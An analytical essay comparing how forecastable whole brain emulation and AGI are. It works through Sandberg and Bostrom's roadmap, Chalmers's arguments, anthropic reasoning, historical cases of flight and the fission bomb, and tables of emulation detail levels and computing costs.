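# Forecasting a technology with a natural precedent and one without: whole brain emulation and AGI

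## The claim that brain emulation is easier to forecast than AGI

Whole brain emulation is a proposed technology for copying a brain into software. Engineers would scan a particular brain in fine detail, use the scan to build a model, and run the model on a computer, where it should behave as the original would. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a machine that can do roughly the full range of cognitive work people can do. Either would put human-level thinking into a computer, but emulation would copy an existing brain, while AGI could have any design that produced the right abilities.

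Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) wrote in *Whole Brain Emulation* that emulation is a formidable engineering and research problem, but that it appears to have a "well-defined goal" that "extrapolations of current technology" seem able to reach. For artificial intelligence, by contrast, they saw no "clear metric of how far we are from success".

The passage takes up two sentences in the introduction to a long technical roadmap, which describes itself as a first draft. The roadmap grew out of a workshop that the Future of Humanity Institute, a research group at Oxford University, held in May 2007 for specialists in neuroscience, brain scanning, computing and nanotechnology. It follows the writer Nick Szabo's rule of "falsifiable design", which says that anyone who proposes an untested technology should list its untested assumptions and experiments that would reduce the uncertainty. As a result,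 the roadmap contains most of the material needed to criticize it.

Sandberg and Bostrom used "artificial intelligence" to mean a radically transformative technology, so AGI is the fair modern reading. They do not predict in this passage that emulation will come first. AGI could be harder to forecast and still arrive sooner.

### What an emulation is

The word "emulation" comes from computer science. A program that emulates an old computer models the contents of its memory and how its processor changes them, but not the underlying electronics. Sandberg and Bostrom applied the idea to brains. In their usage, a simulation reproduces a system's outward results, while an emulation reproduces the internal causal workings that produce those results, at some chosen level of detail.

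They gave a strict version in a footnote. Take a system with state x, which changes by a rule f under inputs I and yields outputs O through a function g:

x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)),  O(t) = g(x(t))

A second system, with its own state X, rule F and output function G, simulates the first if it starts from nearly the same state, receives the same inputs and yields the same outputs within some tolerance. It emulates the first if F is also the same rule as f, allowing for a one-to-one relabelling of states. This extra condition rules out a model that gets the right answers only because someone chose G cleverly. The paper then relaxes the definition, because brains very plausibly contain chaotic dynamics, in which tiny differences at the start grow until two copies diverge. The relaxed version requires only that the model stay within the range of behaviour expected from the original under the same noise.

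*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) keeps the distinction and illustrates it with a language model trained on somebody's diary. Such a model may imitate the diarist's style and opinions well. But if asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it will probably make one up, whereas an emulation would retrieve the memory or report that there is none. A diary holds far too little information to determine the state of its writer's brain. The report counts a model as "whole brain" only if it includes at least 90% of the neurons in the original. It also proposes a set of minimum properties for a "minimal brain emulation", covering such things as wiring, cell types and plasticity. A model that falls short of these would be called a simulation, though one that meets them can still be inaccurate.

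Sandberg and Bostrom divided the work into three stages:

- Scanning. A laboratory preserves the brain, cuts it into pieces it can handle, and images all of it finely enough to show the structures that matter.
- Interpretation. Software cleans up the images, traces the cells, finds the synapses (the junctions where neurons signal to one another), identifies cell types and estimates the numbers that govern how each part behaves.
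- Simulation. A computer with enough memory, processing speed and internal bandwidth runs the resulting model, together with a simulated body and surroundings.

They left open how much about brain function could be deduced from a structural scan alone. Zanichelli and colleagues list the capabilities a little differently: recording brain function in living animals, mapping brain structure, and emulation with embodiment. Recording is now listed separately because a wiring map does not determine how strongly or how often the neurons fire. How detailed an emulation has to be was an open question in 2008 and still is.

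### What counts as AGI

*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) traces the term AGI to a 1997 paper by Mark Gubrud, who used it for systems that rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed, and that people could use wherever a task would otherwise need human intelligence. Shane Legg independently coined the term in 2001 as a title for a book by Ben Goertzel. Under the book's definition, an AGI must have a reasonable degree of self-understanding and self-control, and be able to learn to solve problems that were unknown when it was built.

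Later definitions set different standards. In *Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence*, Adams, Arel and colleagues (2012) adopted a goal from the AI pioneer Nils Nilsson, who thought human-level AI implied that machines could do most of the tasks people do for pay. In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks and colleagues (2025) require the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and score systems from 0 to 100% with tests modelled on those psychologists give to people. Burnell and colleagues, of Google DeepMind, list ten cognitive faculties, from perception to social cognition, and propose comparing a system on each with a representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school.

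These differences can change whether a given machine counts as AGI. In *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, Aguilera Briones (2026) grouped prominent definitions by what they measure, then checked whether each group supported the claim that current generative systems are already AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. On evidence from 2024 and 2025, only a definition based on task performance supported the claim. Definitions based on psychological test profiles or on the efficiency of learning new skills did not, and economic definitions could not settle the question without data on whether machines were replacing workers. A single author chose and scored the definitions, so the exact tally deserves little weight. Still, any forecast date for AGI depends on a definition, so two forecasters whose dates are twenty years apart may agree about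 what every machine will be able to do and when.

Emulation and AGI therefore require different kinds of test. Judging an emulation requires looking inside it, because a machine could do every human job superbly without emulating anyone. Burnell and colleagues take the opposite approach to AGI. Their list covers what a system accomplishes, and they are deliberately neutral about how it does so. An accurate emulation of a healthy adult would presumably also pass most tests for AGI, which is why some people have seen emulation as a route to it.

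### Four questions inside "feasible"

Writers on both technologies ask whether they are feasible, and the word covers at least four questions.

Sandberg and Bostrom's argument that brain emulation is physically possible starts from the physical Church–Turing thesis, which holds that an idealised general-purpose computer can compute any function that a physical system can. If brain activity is such a function, a computer can in principle reproduce it. They added that this does not show that the computation is practical.

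Whether anyone can engineer a brain emulation depends on assumptions listed in the roadmap. Scientists must be able to understand the brain's components well enough to model them accurately, and it must be possible to build a computer that can run the whole model. A process can obey every law of physics without meeting either condition.

A forecast date for emulation is incomplete without a budget. Sandberg and Bostrom estimated dates for a project with $1 million to spend on computing, and calculated that a project with $1 billion could afford the necessary processing power 11 to 19 years sooner, depending on the hardware trend. Some definitions of AGI already include cost. Aguilera Briones cites surveys that asked experts when unaided machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.

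Forecasts of when brain emulation will arrive usually assume that it is physically possible and that engineers can build it. Sandberg (2014), in *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, ran 100,000 random scenarios and found a 50% chance of emulation before 2064, "if it ever arrives". Because this estimate is conditional, it is consistent with his description of the technology, on the paper's first page, as "possibly not even feasible in theory". But the condition is easy to lose. Mandelbaum (2022), in *Everything and More*, a philosophical critique of emulation, left it out and reported the result as Sandberg's 50% confidence that emulation will arise by 2064.

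### The argument in five premises

Sandberg and Bostrom don't lay out the reasoning behind their two sentences step by step, so the reconstruction below fills the gaps from the rest of the roadmap.

1. Brains exist. What emulation aims at is therefore physically possible, and an existing object specifies it.
2. One can state the distance still to go in measurable quantities.
3. Those quantities follow trends, and the trends will last long enough.
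4. Reaching the quantities is sufficient. No new idea has to turn up along the way.
5. For AGI there is no such measure of distance.

Conclusion: forecasting emulation and forecasting AGI call for different methods.

Premise 1 combines the claims that the goal is possible and that it is specified. Sandberg and Bostrom wrote that an exact material copy of a brain would appear to meet all their criteria for success, except possibly personal identity. Their remark is about physical copies, so extending it to software takes a further step.

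For premise 2, they proposed counting the parts a model must contain, multiplying by the computation each part requires per second, and comparing the result with what computers can do. Mandelbaum took the "clear metric" to be how far science is from a complete wiring diagram of the brain, or connectome. These measures may not agree, since a laboratory could have ample computing power but no connectome, or have a connectome without knowing how much computing power it needs to emulate the brain.

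The case for premise 3 was strongest for computer hardware, where a mass market pays for progress regardless of interest in brain emulation. Sandberg and Bostrom thought that the exponential trends in computing would probably continue for some time. They were less confident about tasks that matter mainly to emulation, such as scanning very large volumes of tissue or identifying cell types automatically. Few researchers worked on these tasks, which Sandberg and Bostrom called the hardest part to forecast.

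Premise 4 depends on a distinction between knowing how a piece of cortex is arranged and responds to signals, and knowing why it is arranged that way. Sandberg and Bostrom held that an emulation needs mostly the first kind of knowledge, in the form of a database of low-level facts about the brain and the local rules by which its state changes from moment to moment. In the terms of later writers on forecasting, the remaining work would be grind, which effort and money will finish without new insight. Mandelbaum thought emulation's crucial attraction was that it "need not rely on any conceptual breakthrough". He added in a footnote that this assumes understanding the connectome itself takes no breakthrough in neuroscience, and then devoted much of the article to asking which properties of a brain a copy must preserve. He argued that the path to emulation is much less clear if the chemistry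 of neurons matters as well as their connections. Sandberg and Bostrom had also conceded that some understanding of function is necessary, if only to recognise which data are relevant.

The people trying to build AGI largely agreed with the people who hoped to copy brains on premise 5. Adams and colleagues met in October 2009 to draw up a roadmap, and reported that they had begun with neither a well-defined starting point nor an agreed target. Human intelligence is so varied, they wrote, that a comprehensive and fine-grained measure was "practically impossible". They settled for milestones based on a child's mental development, without specifying a route between them. In 2026 Burnell and colleagues still began from the lack of a clear framework for measuring progress toward AGI. Forecasters now extrapolate from scores on the many tests available, although Burnell and colleagues argued that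 the tests left large gaps, in attention, learning and social cognition among other areas, and lacked robust comparisons with people.

The effect of a false premise depends on which premise it is. If premise 4 is false, extending the trends still gives a date for the arrival of sufficient equipment, but emulation itself could come at any time after that, or never. Sandberg and Bostrom were careful to call their dates the earliest possible. If premise 5 is false and somebody finds a good measure of the distance to AGI, the forecast for emulation is unaffected, but emulation is no longer easier to forecast than AGI.

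### A strong and a weak reading

The conclusion also has two readings. On the strong reading, the two technologies need different kinds of forecasting methods. A forecaster can extend a trend toward emulation, but AGI has no such trend, so the forecaster must rely on something else, such as expert opinion or the history of other inventions. On the weak reading, forecasters use the same methods for both. They break the problem into parts, estimate what each part requires, project the trends and attach probabilities, but the AGI forecast has wider error bars.

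The 2008 roadmap's wording favours the strong reading, since a missing metric is a worse problem than an imprecise one. But Sandberg and Bostrom also wrote in the roadmap that their dates could be compared with forecasts of other technologies, including to consider the risk that artificial intelligence would overtake emulation. That comparison requires estimated dates for both technologies.

Sandberg's 2014 model covers only emulation, but it has elements of both readings. He treated scanning as "basically engineering" and estimated that it would take about ten years from the start of serious work, with a standard deviation of ten. For turning scans into a working model, he used the same method with a wider spread, a standard deviation of thirty years, as in the weak reading. He then added that there was most likely no way to estimate progress on such an open-ended problem, because by the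 time anyone knows which past projects it resembles, it is too late for that knowledge to help. This is the strong reading's claim about AGI, applied to the middle stage of emulation.

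## What the existence of brains proves

Premise 1 of the argument is that brains exist, so what emulation aims at is physically possible, and there is an object that specifies it. But if the existence of brains counts in favour of emulation, it also counts in favour of AGI, arguably more directly, because a brain is an example of general intelligence but not of emulation. How far the premise separates the two technologies depends on what kind of precedent a brain is.

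### Four kinds of precedent

The natural precedent for a technology can be a function, such as reasoning. People reason, so no law of physics forbids it. Whole brain emulation has a looser precedent, because although human behaviour exists, an emulation would be a second system that reproduces the workings of one particular brain, and no natural process makes such copies. Even identical twins, who share their genes, acquire their own memories.

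A process that produces the function is another kind of evidence, because it shows that the function can arise without a designer. Evolution produced brains, and growth and learning turn a fertilised egg into a thinking adult in about two decades. Chalmers (2010) remarked in *The Singularity* that biological reproduction is currently the standard method of creating human-level intelligence.

An engineer learns more from small artificial versions. Sandberg and Bostrom noted in 2008 that most computer models of neural systems were far simpler than the systems themselves. Their exceptions included the lobster's stomatogastric ganglion, a cluster of nerve cells, and the spinal network that drives a lamprey's swimming. It was harder to say what a small version of AGI would be. A chess program can beat every human player, but its methods do not carry over easily to other tasks. General-purpose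 language models are better candidates because a single system does many kinds of work.

The last kind is the finished artefact. Nobody has emulated a human brain. Whether anyone has built an AGI depends on the definition, as Aguilera Briones found. The table applies the same four headings to two older technologies shortly before they arrived.

| Precedent | Whole brain emulation | AGI | Powered flight in 1900 | Fission bomb in early 1940 |
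|---|---|---|---|---|
| Function in nature | Human thought, but no copies of a particular mind | Human general intelligence | Birds, bats and insects | None known |
| Process that produces it | None | Evolution, growth and learning | Evolution and growth | None known |
| Small artificial version | Models of very small neural circuits | Single-task programs, later general-purpose language models | Gliders and small powered models | None, though laboratories had split individual nuclei |
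| Finished artefact | None | Disputed | None | None |

In every row, AGI has at least as good a precedent as emulation. So if emulation is easier to forecast, the reason cannot be that it has a natural precedent and AGI lacks one.

### From emulation to AI

Chalmers went further and used the prospect of emulation as evidence for AI. The emulation argument runs:

1. The human brain is a machine.
2. We will have the capacity to emulate this machine before long.
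3. If we emulate this machine, there will be AI.

Conclusion: absent defeaters, there will be AI before long.

"AI" here means a system at least as intelligent as an average human, and "before long" means within centuries. A defeater is anything that keeps intelligent beings from using their capacity to create other intelligent systems, such as nuclear war, lack of interest or a deliberate ban.

Chalmers defines a machine as a complex system whose parts obey laws and interact lawfully. Biology suggests that every organ, including the brain, fits this description. He bases Premise 2 on two claims, that people can simulate microphysical processes as closely as they like and that a close enough simulation of those processes will emulate any machine. He also cites steady progress in understanding and simulating biological systems. Premise 3 is nearly true by definition, because an emulation reproduces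 the brain's approximate patterns of behaviour, and he counts a system that behaves that way as intelligent.

Each premise has opponents. The philosopher J. R. Lucas argued from Gödel's theorem, a result about the limits of formal systems, that people are more sophisticated than any machine. Hubert Dreyfus and Roger Penrose held that no computational machine could emulate human thought. Chalmers replied that an AI need not be a conventional computer, or a computer at all. If the brain relies on quantum processes that no algorithm captures, as Penrose believes, engineers could build a device that uses the same processes. This reply defends the conclusion about AI but not emulation as Sandberg and Bostrom proposed it, because their case assumes that a general-purpose computer can compute whatever a brain does.

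John Searle and Ned Block raised a different objection, that an emulation might behave like a person without having a mind. Chalmers set this aside and measured intelligence by behaviour alone, because machines that behaved as if they were superintelligent would transform the world whether or not they were conscious. He took more seriously the possibility that nonphysical processes affect what the brain does and cannot be emulated. He saw little evidence for this but did not consider the question settled.

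Premise 2 matters most to a forecaster, but the support for it gives little indication of timing. The cultural theorist Arkady Plotnitsky suggested that the brain might be too complex to emulate any time soon. In *The Singularity: A Reply*, Chalmers responded with a rough schedule. He thought it more than likely that by the end of this century people will simulate individual cells, their connections and their plasticity very well. He allowed a second century for whatever remains of the internal structure of neurons and the overall architecture, and a third for the body and its surroundings. He called these seat-of-the-pants estimates, "not science". He was also a little sceptical of Sandberg and Bostrom's suggestion that emulation might take only decades.

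The argument has a consequence for the comparison with AGI. If an emulation of a healthy adult would count as AGI, then AGI cannot arrive later than emulation. For any year t:

P(AGI by t) ≥ P(emulation by t)

In Sandberg's 2014 model, emulation has a 50% chance of arriving before 2064 if it ever arrives. Someone who accepts the model and thinks emulation is 60% likely ever to arrive should give it a 30% chance by then. They should give AGI at least the same chance, because an emulation would count as AGI. The exception is definitions of AGI that include cost, since an early emulation might be far more expensive than a human worker. Under other definitions, a good measure of the distance to emulation also puts an upper limit on the distance to AGI. Premise 5, that AGI has no measure of distance, is then too strong.

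### What evolution's success shows

Chalmers offered a second route to the same conclusion, the evolutionary argument:

1. Evolution produced human-level intelligence.
2. If evolution produced human-level intelligence, then we can produce AI before long.

Conclusion: absent defeaters, there will be AI before long.

Evolution has no foresight and people have some, so people should be able to produce intelligence much faster. Critics could reply that evolution needed supernatural help or extraordinary luck. To make that disagreement explicit, he suggested adding "mechanically and nonmiraculously" to both premises. The roboticist Hans Moravec had made a similar argument in 1976. He wrote that birds, bats and insects had shown that flight was possible before people mastered it, and that natural examples of intelligence should likewise give people great confidence of matching them "in short order".

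Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, distinguish two arguments for the feasibility of AI based on the evolution of intelligence. The first is that evolution's success suggests the problem is not extremely difficult, so engineers will probably solve it by some method of their own. The second is that engineers could rerun evolution on computers, so this argument's strength depends on how much computing that would take. Both assume that intelligence was not exceptionally hard to evolve.

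The fact that human-level intelligence evolved on Earth may not show how likely it is to evolve on a planet with life, because of what philosophers call an observation selection effect. Whether such intelligence develops on most planets with life or on only one in 10^1000, every civilisation that looks into its own past will find that evolution produced it.

What the existence of brains proves depends on an unsettled question about how to reason from one's own existence. Shulman and Bostrom explained the dispute with a coin toss. God creates ten people if the coin lands heads and a thousand if it lands tails, and puts them in separate numbered rooms. You learn that you are in one of the first ten rooms. Under the self-sampling assumption, you reason as if you were a random draw from all the observers of your kind who exist. Everyone is in the first ten rooms if the coin landed heads, but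 only 1% of people are if it landed tails, so the probability of heads becomes 1/(1 + 1/100), or 100/101. Under the self-indication assumption, your existence is also evidence for hypotheses with more observers. Tails is then a hundred times as likely as heads before you learn that you are in one of the first ten rooms, and the two are equally likely afterwards.

The self-indication assumption overwhelmingly favours the hypothesis that intelligence evolves easily, because many more observers would then exist. Shulman and Bostrom acknowledged that it may seem objectionable to draw such a strong empirical conclusion almost without looking at any evidence. The assumption also makes it certain that the world contains infinitely many observers like us, provided the initial probability of this is above zero. Under the self-sampling assumption alone, the objection to the evolutionary argument stands,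 and a defender of the argument needs evidence beyond what the existence of observers already guarantees.

Convergent evolution, in which separate lineages independently develop similar abilities, is evidence of that kind, because people would be here to study the subject whether or not octopuses were clever. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses lived at least 560 million years ago and was a tiny wormlike creature with a very primitive nervous system. Octopuses later developed memory, visual communication and tool use. Crows and elephants, whose lineages split from ours about 300 million and 100 million years ago, also use tools. Primitive nervous systems therefore probably did not develop into fairly capable brains by a freak accident.

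This reply has gaps, most of which Shulman and Bostrom pointed out themselves. An octopus brain may work in a way that evolution could never have extended to human-level thought. The common ancestor may already have had an improbable innovation that all its clever descendants relied on, much as eyes in very different animals use the same family of proteins. No other living species has reached the human level either, although the first species to reach it may stop others from following.

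The timing of human evolution also makes it look very unlikely that intelligence required hundreds of hard steps. An evolutionary innovation is a hard step if its expected waiting time is longer than the planet's entire habitable period. In the simplest model, on a planet where n hard steps all succeed in time, the chance that the last one comes within the first fraction f of the habitable period is f^n. If Earth has been habitable for 4.4 billion years out of 5.5 billion, f is 0.8. The economist Robin Hanson calculated that with seven hard steps, only 21% of planets with intelligent life would have produced it this early. With twenty steps, the same formula gives about 1%. Under this model, it is also very unlikely that evolution took two or more hard steps after the human and chimpanzee lines split about 6 million years ago.

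A handful of hard steps could still make intelligence extremely rare. The physicist Brandon Carter used the late arrival of humans to argue that it is. There is no obvious reason why the typical time for intelligence to evolve should be close to the lifetime of a star. If it were much shorter, we should expect to have appeared earlier, so the typical time is probably much longer. Overall, Shulman and Bostrom judged that the self-indication assumption supports the evolutionary argument strongly and that self-sampling perhaps supports it moderately. Chalmers, though fairly sympathetic to the self-indication assumption, chose to rely mainly on the emulation argument and give the evolutionary argument a secondary role.

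### An original to copy

The selection effect weakens conclusions about the process that made brains, but not conclusions about brains themselves. Billions of them exist, and scanning one does not depend on how likely they were to evolve. Emulation researchers can measure a brain where theory is incomplete, and can compare their model with it afterwards. The designers of an AGI can compare its abilities with those of people, but they cannot get a design from that comparison.

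This difference is real, but having an original to copy does not settle which of its properties to reproduce. Sandberg and Bostrom called the choice of "relevant properties" a crucial issue and illustrated it with old computers. A programmer who wants only the result of a calculation can let the new machine do the arithmetic its own way, but one who wants to reproduce an analogue video effect may have to simulate the electronics in detail. Having the old computer does not tell the programmer which of these is needed. People trying to emulate a brain would face the same difficulty, with far more properties to choose from.

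Copying a brain and designing an AI partly overlap. Computational neuroscientists build networks from simplified neurons and learning rules, and Sandberg and Bostrom noted that these networks can themselves learn and recognise patterns. An AI designer can therefore borrow from the brain without copying a particular person's or animal's brain.

The brain being copied also limits what emulation alone can achieve. Chalmers observed that brain emulation is not obviously an "extendible" method, meaning one that people can easily improve to get more intelligent systems. Past a certain point, improving an emulation only makes it a more faithful copy. To exceed human intelligence, its makers would have to modify the copy, run it faster or in large groups, or use what they learned from it to build something else.

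### Birds and the aeroplane

We can check Moravec's comparison with flight because, before anyone had flown an aeroplane, several people wrote down what they thought birds proved. In November 1885, an article in the American magazine Popular Science Monthly correctly argued that flying machines were possible, and ended by saying that the birds "completely refute the arguments" of people who thought otherwise.

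The article was also right that engineers should not copy a bird's wingbeat. It argued that a screw propeller is more efficient than any fish, and that nobody would build a steam road-wagon by imitating the action of a horse. But its own ideas about design were poor. It insisted that a flying machine should first be able to lift itself from the ground, so it dismissed designs by William Henson, John Stringfellow and Thomas Moy that used fixed surfaces for lift and propellers for forward speed. Stringfellow's model had three such surfaces stacked one above another, and the article said that no large machine built that way could be of practical value. The aeroplane that Wilbur and Orville Wright flew in December 1903 had two stacked wings and a pair of propellers, and it gathered speed along a rail before it rose.

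The author also tried to calculate what flight required. A 600-pound machine with wings in the same proportion to its weight as an Australian crane's would have 246 square feet of wing. To rise straight up, it would have to drive air downwards at about 22 miles an hour, which would take at least 18 horsepower. At about the time of this estimate, the lightest steam motor weighed 60 pounds per horsepower, according to the engineer Octave Chanute, who gave the figure fifteen years later when he introduced Wright's lecture *Some Aeronautical Experiments* (1901). At that rate, an 18-horsepower engine alone would have weighed 1,080 pounds, nearly twice as much as the whole machine. People could therefore measure the gap between the engines they had and the engine they needed, and by 1901 engineers had narrowed it a great deal.

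By 1901 the engine was no longer the main obstacle to flight. According to Wilbur Wright's lecture, reprinted in *The Wright Brothers*, people already knew how to build wings, and engines and propellers light and powerful enough to drive them, but they still could not balance and steer. Wright said the age of flying machines would arrive once somebody solved that problem. He had identified the problem well, but that didn't tell him when it would be solved. He later recalled telling Orville that same year that men would not fly for fifty years. A chart of engine weights wouldn't have helped predict the date either, because the remaining problem was control.

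The eminent astronomer Simon Newcomb drew a pessimistic lesson from the same animals. In *Is the Airship Coming?* (September 1901), he accepted that a mechanical bird no heavier than a real one would fly. But doubling every dimension of a machine multiplies its weight by eight and its wing area by only four, so larger machines are at a disadvantage. He saw the same principle in nature, where flying animals get no bigger than the condor, which is much lighter than a man. He concluded that a machine able to carry one person would need some new metal or new force, and that the first successful flyer would be "the handiwork of a watchmaker" and carry nothing heavier than an insect.

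The geometry is correct, but lift also increases with speed, so a heavier flyer does not necessarily need wings in proportion to its weight. Popular Science Monthly had already printed figures that pointed to this. A gnat has 48.9 square feet of wing per pound of body and an Australian crane has 0.41, yet the crane makes long journeys. Newcomb's error does show a general limit on natural precedents. Birds proved that something the size of a condor could fly, but not that something much heavier, such as a person with an engine, could.

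Two years later, *The New York Times* used evolution to estimate how long human flight would take. Its editorial of 9 October 1903, which IFLScience quotes, mocked a failed flight test by Samuel Langley, the head of the Smithsonian Institution. The newspaper argued that if evolution needed a thousand years to give easy flight to a bird with rudimentary wings, or ten thousand for one with no wings, engineers might need at least a million. The Wrights flew 69 days later. The newspaper expected no quick results because evolution had been slow, while Moravec expected them because evolution had succeeded. The time evolution needed is not enough by itself to predict how long engineers will take.

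Aircraft designers learned from birds, though not mainly about propulsion. Wilbur Wright wrote to Chanute in 1900 that buzzards seemed to recover their balance by twisting the tips of their wings, and he and his brother steered their machines partly by twisting the wings. A casual observer would probably have missed the twisting. As Wright told an audience of engineers in 1901, people who watch a bird suppose it has nothing to think about but flapping.

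Once the Wrights had built an aeroplane, the French knew that a solution existed, but they still had to find one for themselves, and it was hard to predict when they would. Three aviation pioneers in France forecast that their country would surpass the Wrights within three months. Two years later, Wright noted in *Wilbur Wright to Octave Chanute* that events had overturned or repeatedly amended every prediction except the brothers' own, that an independent solution would take at least five years.

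### The fission bomb

In 1940 nobody knew of anything in nature that resembled a fission bomb, so the case for the bomb had to come from physics. Uranium ore at Oklo, in Gabon, had sustained a chain reaction about two billion years earlier, but scientists discovered this only in 1972, and the ore had behaved like a slow reactor.

In December 1938 Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann found barium in uranium that they had bombarded with neutrons, and within weeks Lise Meitner and Otto Frisch explained that uranium nuclei were splitting. Experiments in 1939 showed that each split, or fission, releases more than one new neutron on average. If more than one of these splits another nucleus, the number of fissions grows exponentially. Too many neutrons escape through the surface of a small lump of uranium, so the reaction dies out below a critical mass.

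Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, refugee physicists in Birmingham, estimated the critical mass of the rare isotope uranium-235 in a memorandum of March 1940. The critical radius depends on how far a neutron travels before it strikes a nucleus. That distance is 1/(nσ), where n is the number of nuclei per unit volume and σ, the cross-section, is the effective target area of each nucleus. Frisch and Peierls took σ to be 10^-23 square centimetres and calculated a radius of about 2 centimetres and a mass of about 600 grams. Earlier estimates, for ordinary uranium, were many tonnes.

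Nobody had yet separated enough uranium-235 to measure how it responded to fast neutrons, so Frisch and Peierls inferred the cross-section from theory, and their figure was several times too large. They estimated a critical mass of about 600 grams, but a bare sphere of uranium-235 needs about 50 kilograms. Their conclusion still held despite this roughly eightyfold error, because an aircraft can carry 50 kilograms of uranium.

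The calculation was less informative about design. Frisch and Peierls proposed keeping the uranium in separate pieces and bringing them together quickly. The bomb dropped on Hiroshima did this with a gun that fired one piece into the other. The Los Alamos laboratory planned a similar gun for plutonium, but in 1944 its scientists found that plutonium made in reactors gives off so many stray neutrons that the reaction would start too early and blow the pieces apart. They had to switch to a much harder design, in which explosives compress a sphere of plutonium.

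The MAUD Committee, which studied the bomb for the British government, reported in July 1941 that the material for a first weapon could be ready by the end of 1943. Enough separated uranium was ready in the summer of 1945, after the United States had spent about $2 billion on the whole project. An error of about a year and a half is small compared with Wright's fifty years or the newspaper's million years. But by 1941 the scientists knew the mechanism, and much of the remaining work was separating isotopes on an industrial scale, for governments at war. In 1933, before anyone knew of fission, Ernest Rutherford had dismissed hopes of getting power from atoms as moonshine.

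People had long known from watching birds that flight was possible, but they couldn't use that to predict when the aeroplane would be invented. Physicists could roughly predict when the atomic bomb could be built because they could say how much fissile material it needed. To make a similar prediction for brain emulation, a forecaster would have to know how much of the brain's detail a working copy must reproduce.

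## Whether brain emulation has a measurable target

Premise 2 is that forecasters can state the distance to brain emulation in measurable quantities. To do that, they need to define success and specify how much of the brain's detail a successful model must include. Sandberg and Bostrom offered nine definitions of success and eleven levels of detail.

### Nine criteria for success

The definitions run from an inventory of the brain's parts to the survival of a person.

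| Criterion | What counts as meeting it |
|---|---|
| 1a. Parts list | An inventory of all the brain's objects on one size scale, with their properties and interactions |
| 1b. Complete scan | A high-resolution 3D scan of a whole brain |
| 2. Brain database | A database that combines the scan and the parts list |
| 3. Functional brain emulation | A running model with a substantial range of basic brain activity, such as slow-wave sleep or wakefulness |
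| 4. Species generic brain emulation | The full range of behaviour and learning capacity typical of the species |
| 5. Individual brain emulation | Activity characteristic of one particular brain, with most of its memories and skills |
| 6a. Social role-fit emulation | The ability to fill a social role, for example by doing every task in a normally human job |
| 6b. Mind emulation | Subjective experience of the kind the original brain would have produced |
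| 6c. Personal identity emulation | Being a continuation of the original person |

Progress toward a scan or a database is easy to measure, because a laboratory can count the cubic millimetres it has imaged or the neurons it has traced and work out what fraction of the brain remains. But as Sandberg and Bostrom pointed out, a scan, a parts list and a database are only milestones on the way to an emulation.

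Criteria 4 and 6a describe what a system can do, much like definitions of AGI. Criterion 6a, doing every task in a human job, is close to Nils Nilsson's goal for human-level AI, and progress toward it is just as hard to measure. Nobody has a scale that shows how far a model that sleeps and wakes is from one that can learn a trade.

Criterion 5 has no counterpart in AGI, because only an emulation has an original to match. The emulation's activity must resemble the original brain's more closely than any other brain's does. If d measures how much the activity of two brains differs, E is the emulation and A is the original, then:

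d(E, A) < d(B, A) for every other brain B

The errors in the copy must therefore be smaller than the natural differences between individuals. Researchers could in principle test this, but they would first have to choose d, and Sandberg and Bostrom did not propose one.

They set criteria 6a to 6c aside as poorly understood and hard to turn into tests. Their plan also doesn't need a scale of behaviour, because it assumes that the higher criteria follow from the lower ones. If the scan and the parts list are detailed enough, a model built from them should behave as the brain does, but how much detail is enough remains an open question.

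### Scale separation

No computer could track every atom in a brain, so brain emulation works only if engineers can leave out most of the detail. They can do so if the brain has scale separation, meaning its behaviour at some larger scale does not depend on the details of a smaller one.

Sandberg and Bostrom gave two examples of systems that have this property. In a laser, atoms interact with an oscillating electromagnetic field, but a physicist can accurately simulate how the beam's modes grow and decay without modelling the atoms. In a computer, logic operations are separate enough from electric currents that an emulator can work with bits alone. Turbulent fluids lack this property because large and small eddies keep affecting one another, so nobody can predict the large-scale flow without simulating the small-scale flow.

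It isn't obvious that a brain is more like a computer than like a turbulent fluid. Sandberg and Bostrom cited an experiment in which stimulating individual neurons influenced an animal's decisions about what it sensed. Small disturbances can therefore sometimes grow into differences in behaviour. This result counts against leaving individual neurons out of an emulation, but it doesn't show that anything smaller than a neuron matters.

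They suggested several places where the cut-off might lie. A simple model of how a synapse changes signals might replace its detailed chemistry, or concentrations of a substance might replace its individual molecules. They thought it less likely that modellers could ignore single neurons and track only minicolumns, which are small groups of neurons in the cortex. They wrote that whole brain emulation is infeasible if the brain has no cut-off. Nobody has yet measured how much detail an emulation needs, and there may be no workable amount to find.

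### The cost of each level

Sandberg and Bostrom adapted their levels from ones introduced by John Fiala, a participant in the 2007 workshop. Each level from 4 to 10 keeps the contents of the previous level and adds something smaller. The right-hand column gives Sandberg and Bostrom's estimate of the computing speed needed to run a human brain in real time.

| Level | What the model keeps track of | FLOP/s |
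|---|---|---|
| 1. Computational module | High-level information processing, as in classic AI | No estimate |
| 2. Brain region connectivity | Brain regions and the links between them | No estimate |
| 3. Analog network population model | Average activity of neurons or groups of neurons | 10^15 |
| 4. Spiking neural network | The firing of individual neurons and the state of synapses | 10^18 |
| 5. Electrophysiology | Ion channels, currents and voltages in each part of a neuron | 10^22 |
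| 6. Metabolome | Concentrations of metabolites and neurotransmitters | 10^25 |
| 7. Proteome | Concentrations of proteins, and gene expression | 10^26 |
| 8. States of protein complexes | How proteins fit together | 10^27 |
| 9. Distribution of complexes | Where protein complexes are inside the cell | 10^30 |
| 10. Single molecules | The position and random behaviour of each molecule | 10^43 |
| 11. Quantum | Quantum interactions in and between molecules | No estimate |

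For electrophysiology, Sandberg and Bostrom divided the brain's neurons into 10^15 compartments, allowed 10^3 operations for each at every time step, and took 10^4 steps per second:

10^15 × 10^3 × 10^4 = 10^22 FLOP/s

For single molecules, the factors are 10^25 molecules, 10^3 operations and 10^15 steps.

The roadmap describes its counts as order-of-magnitude estimates and "quite debatable", and some of the figures don't agree with one another. The factors for spiking neurons multiply to 10^19, but the published total is 10^18. An appendix considers a model with the same 10^15 compartments as the electrophysiology estimate, but its result of 1.2 × 10^18 FLOP/s is nearly ten thousand times lower. The electrophysiology estimate counts about a thousand operations per compartment at every time step, while the appendix counts 1,200 per compartment only once.

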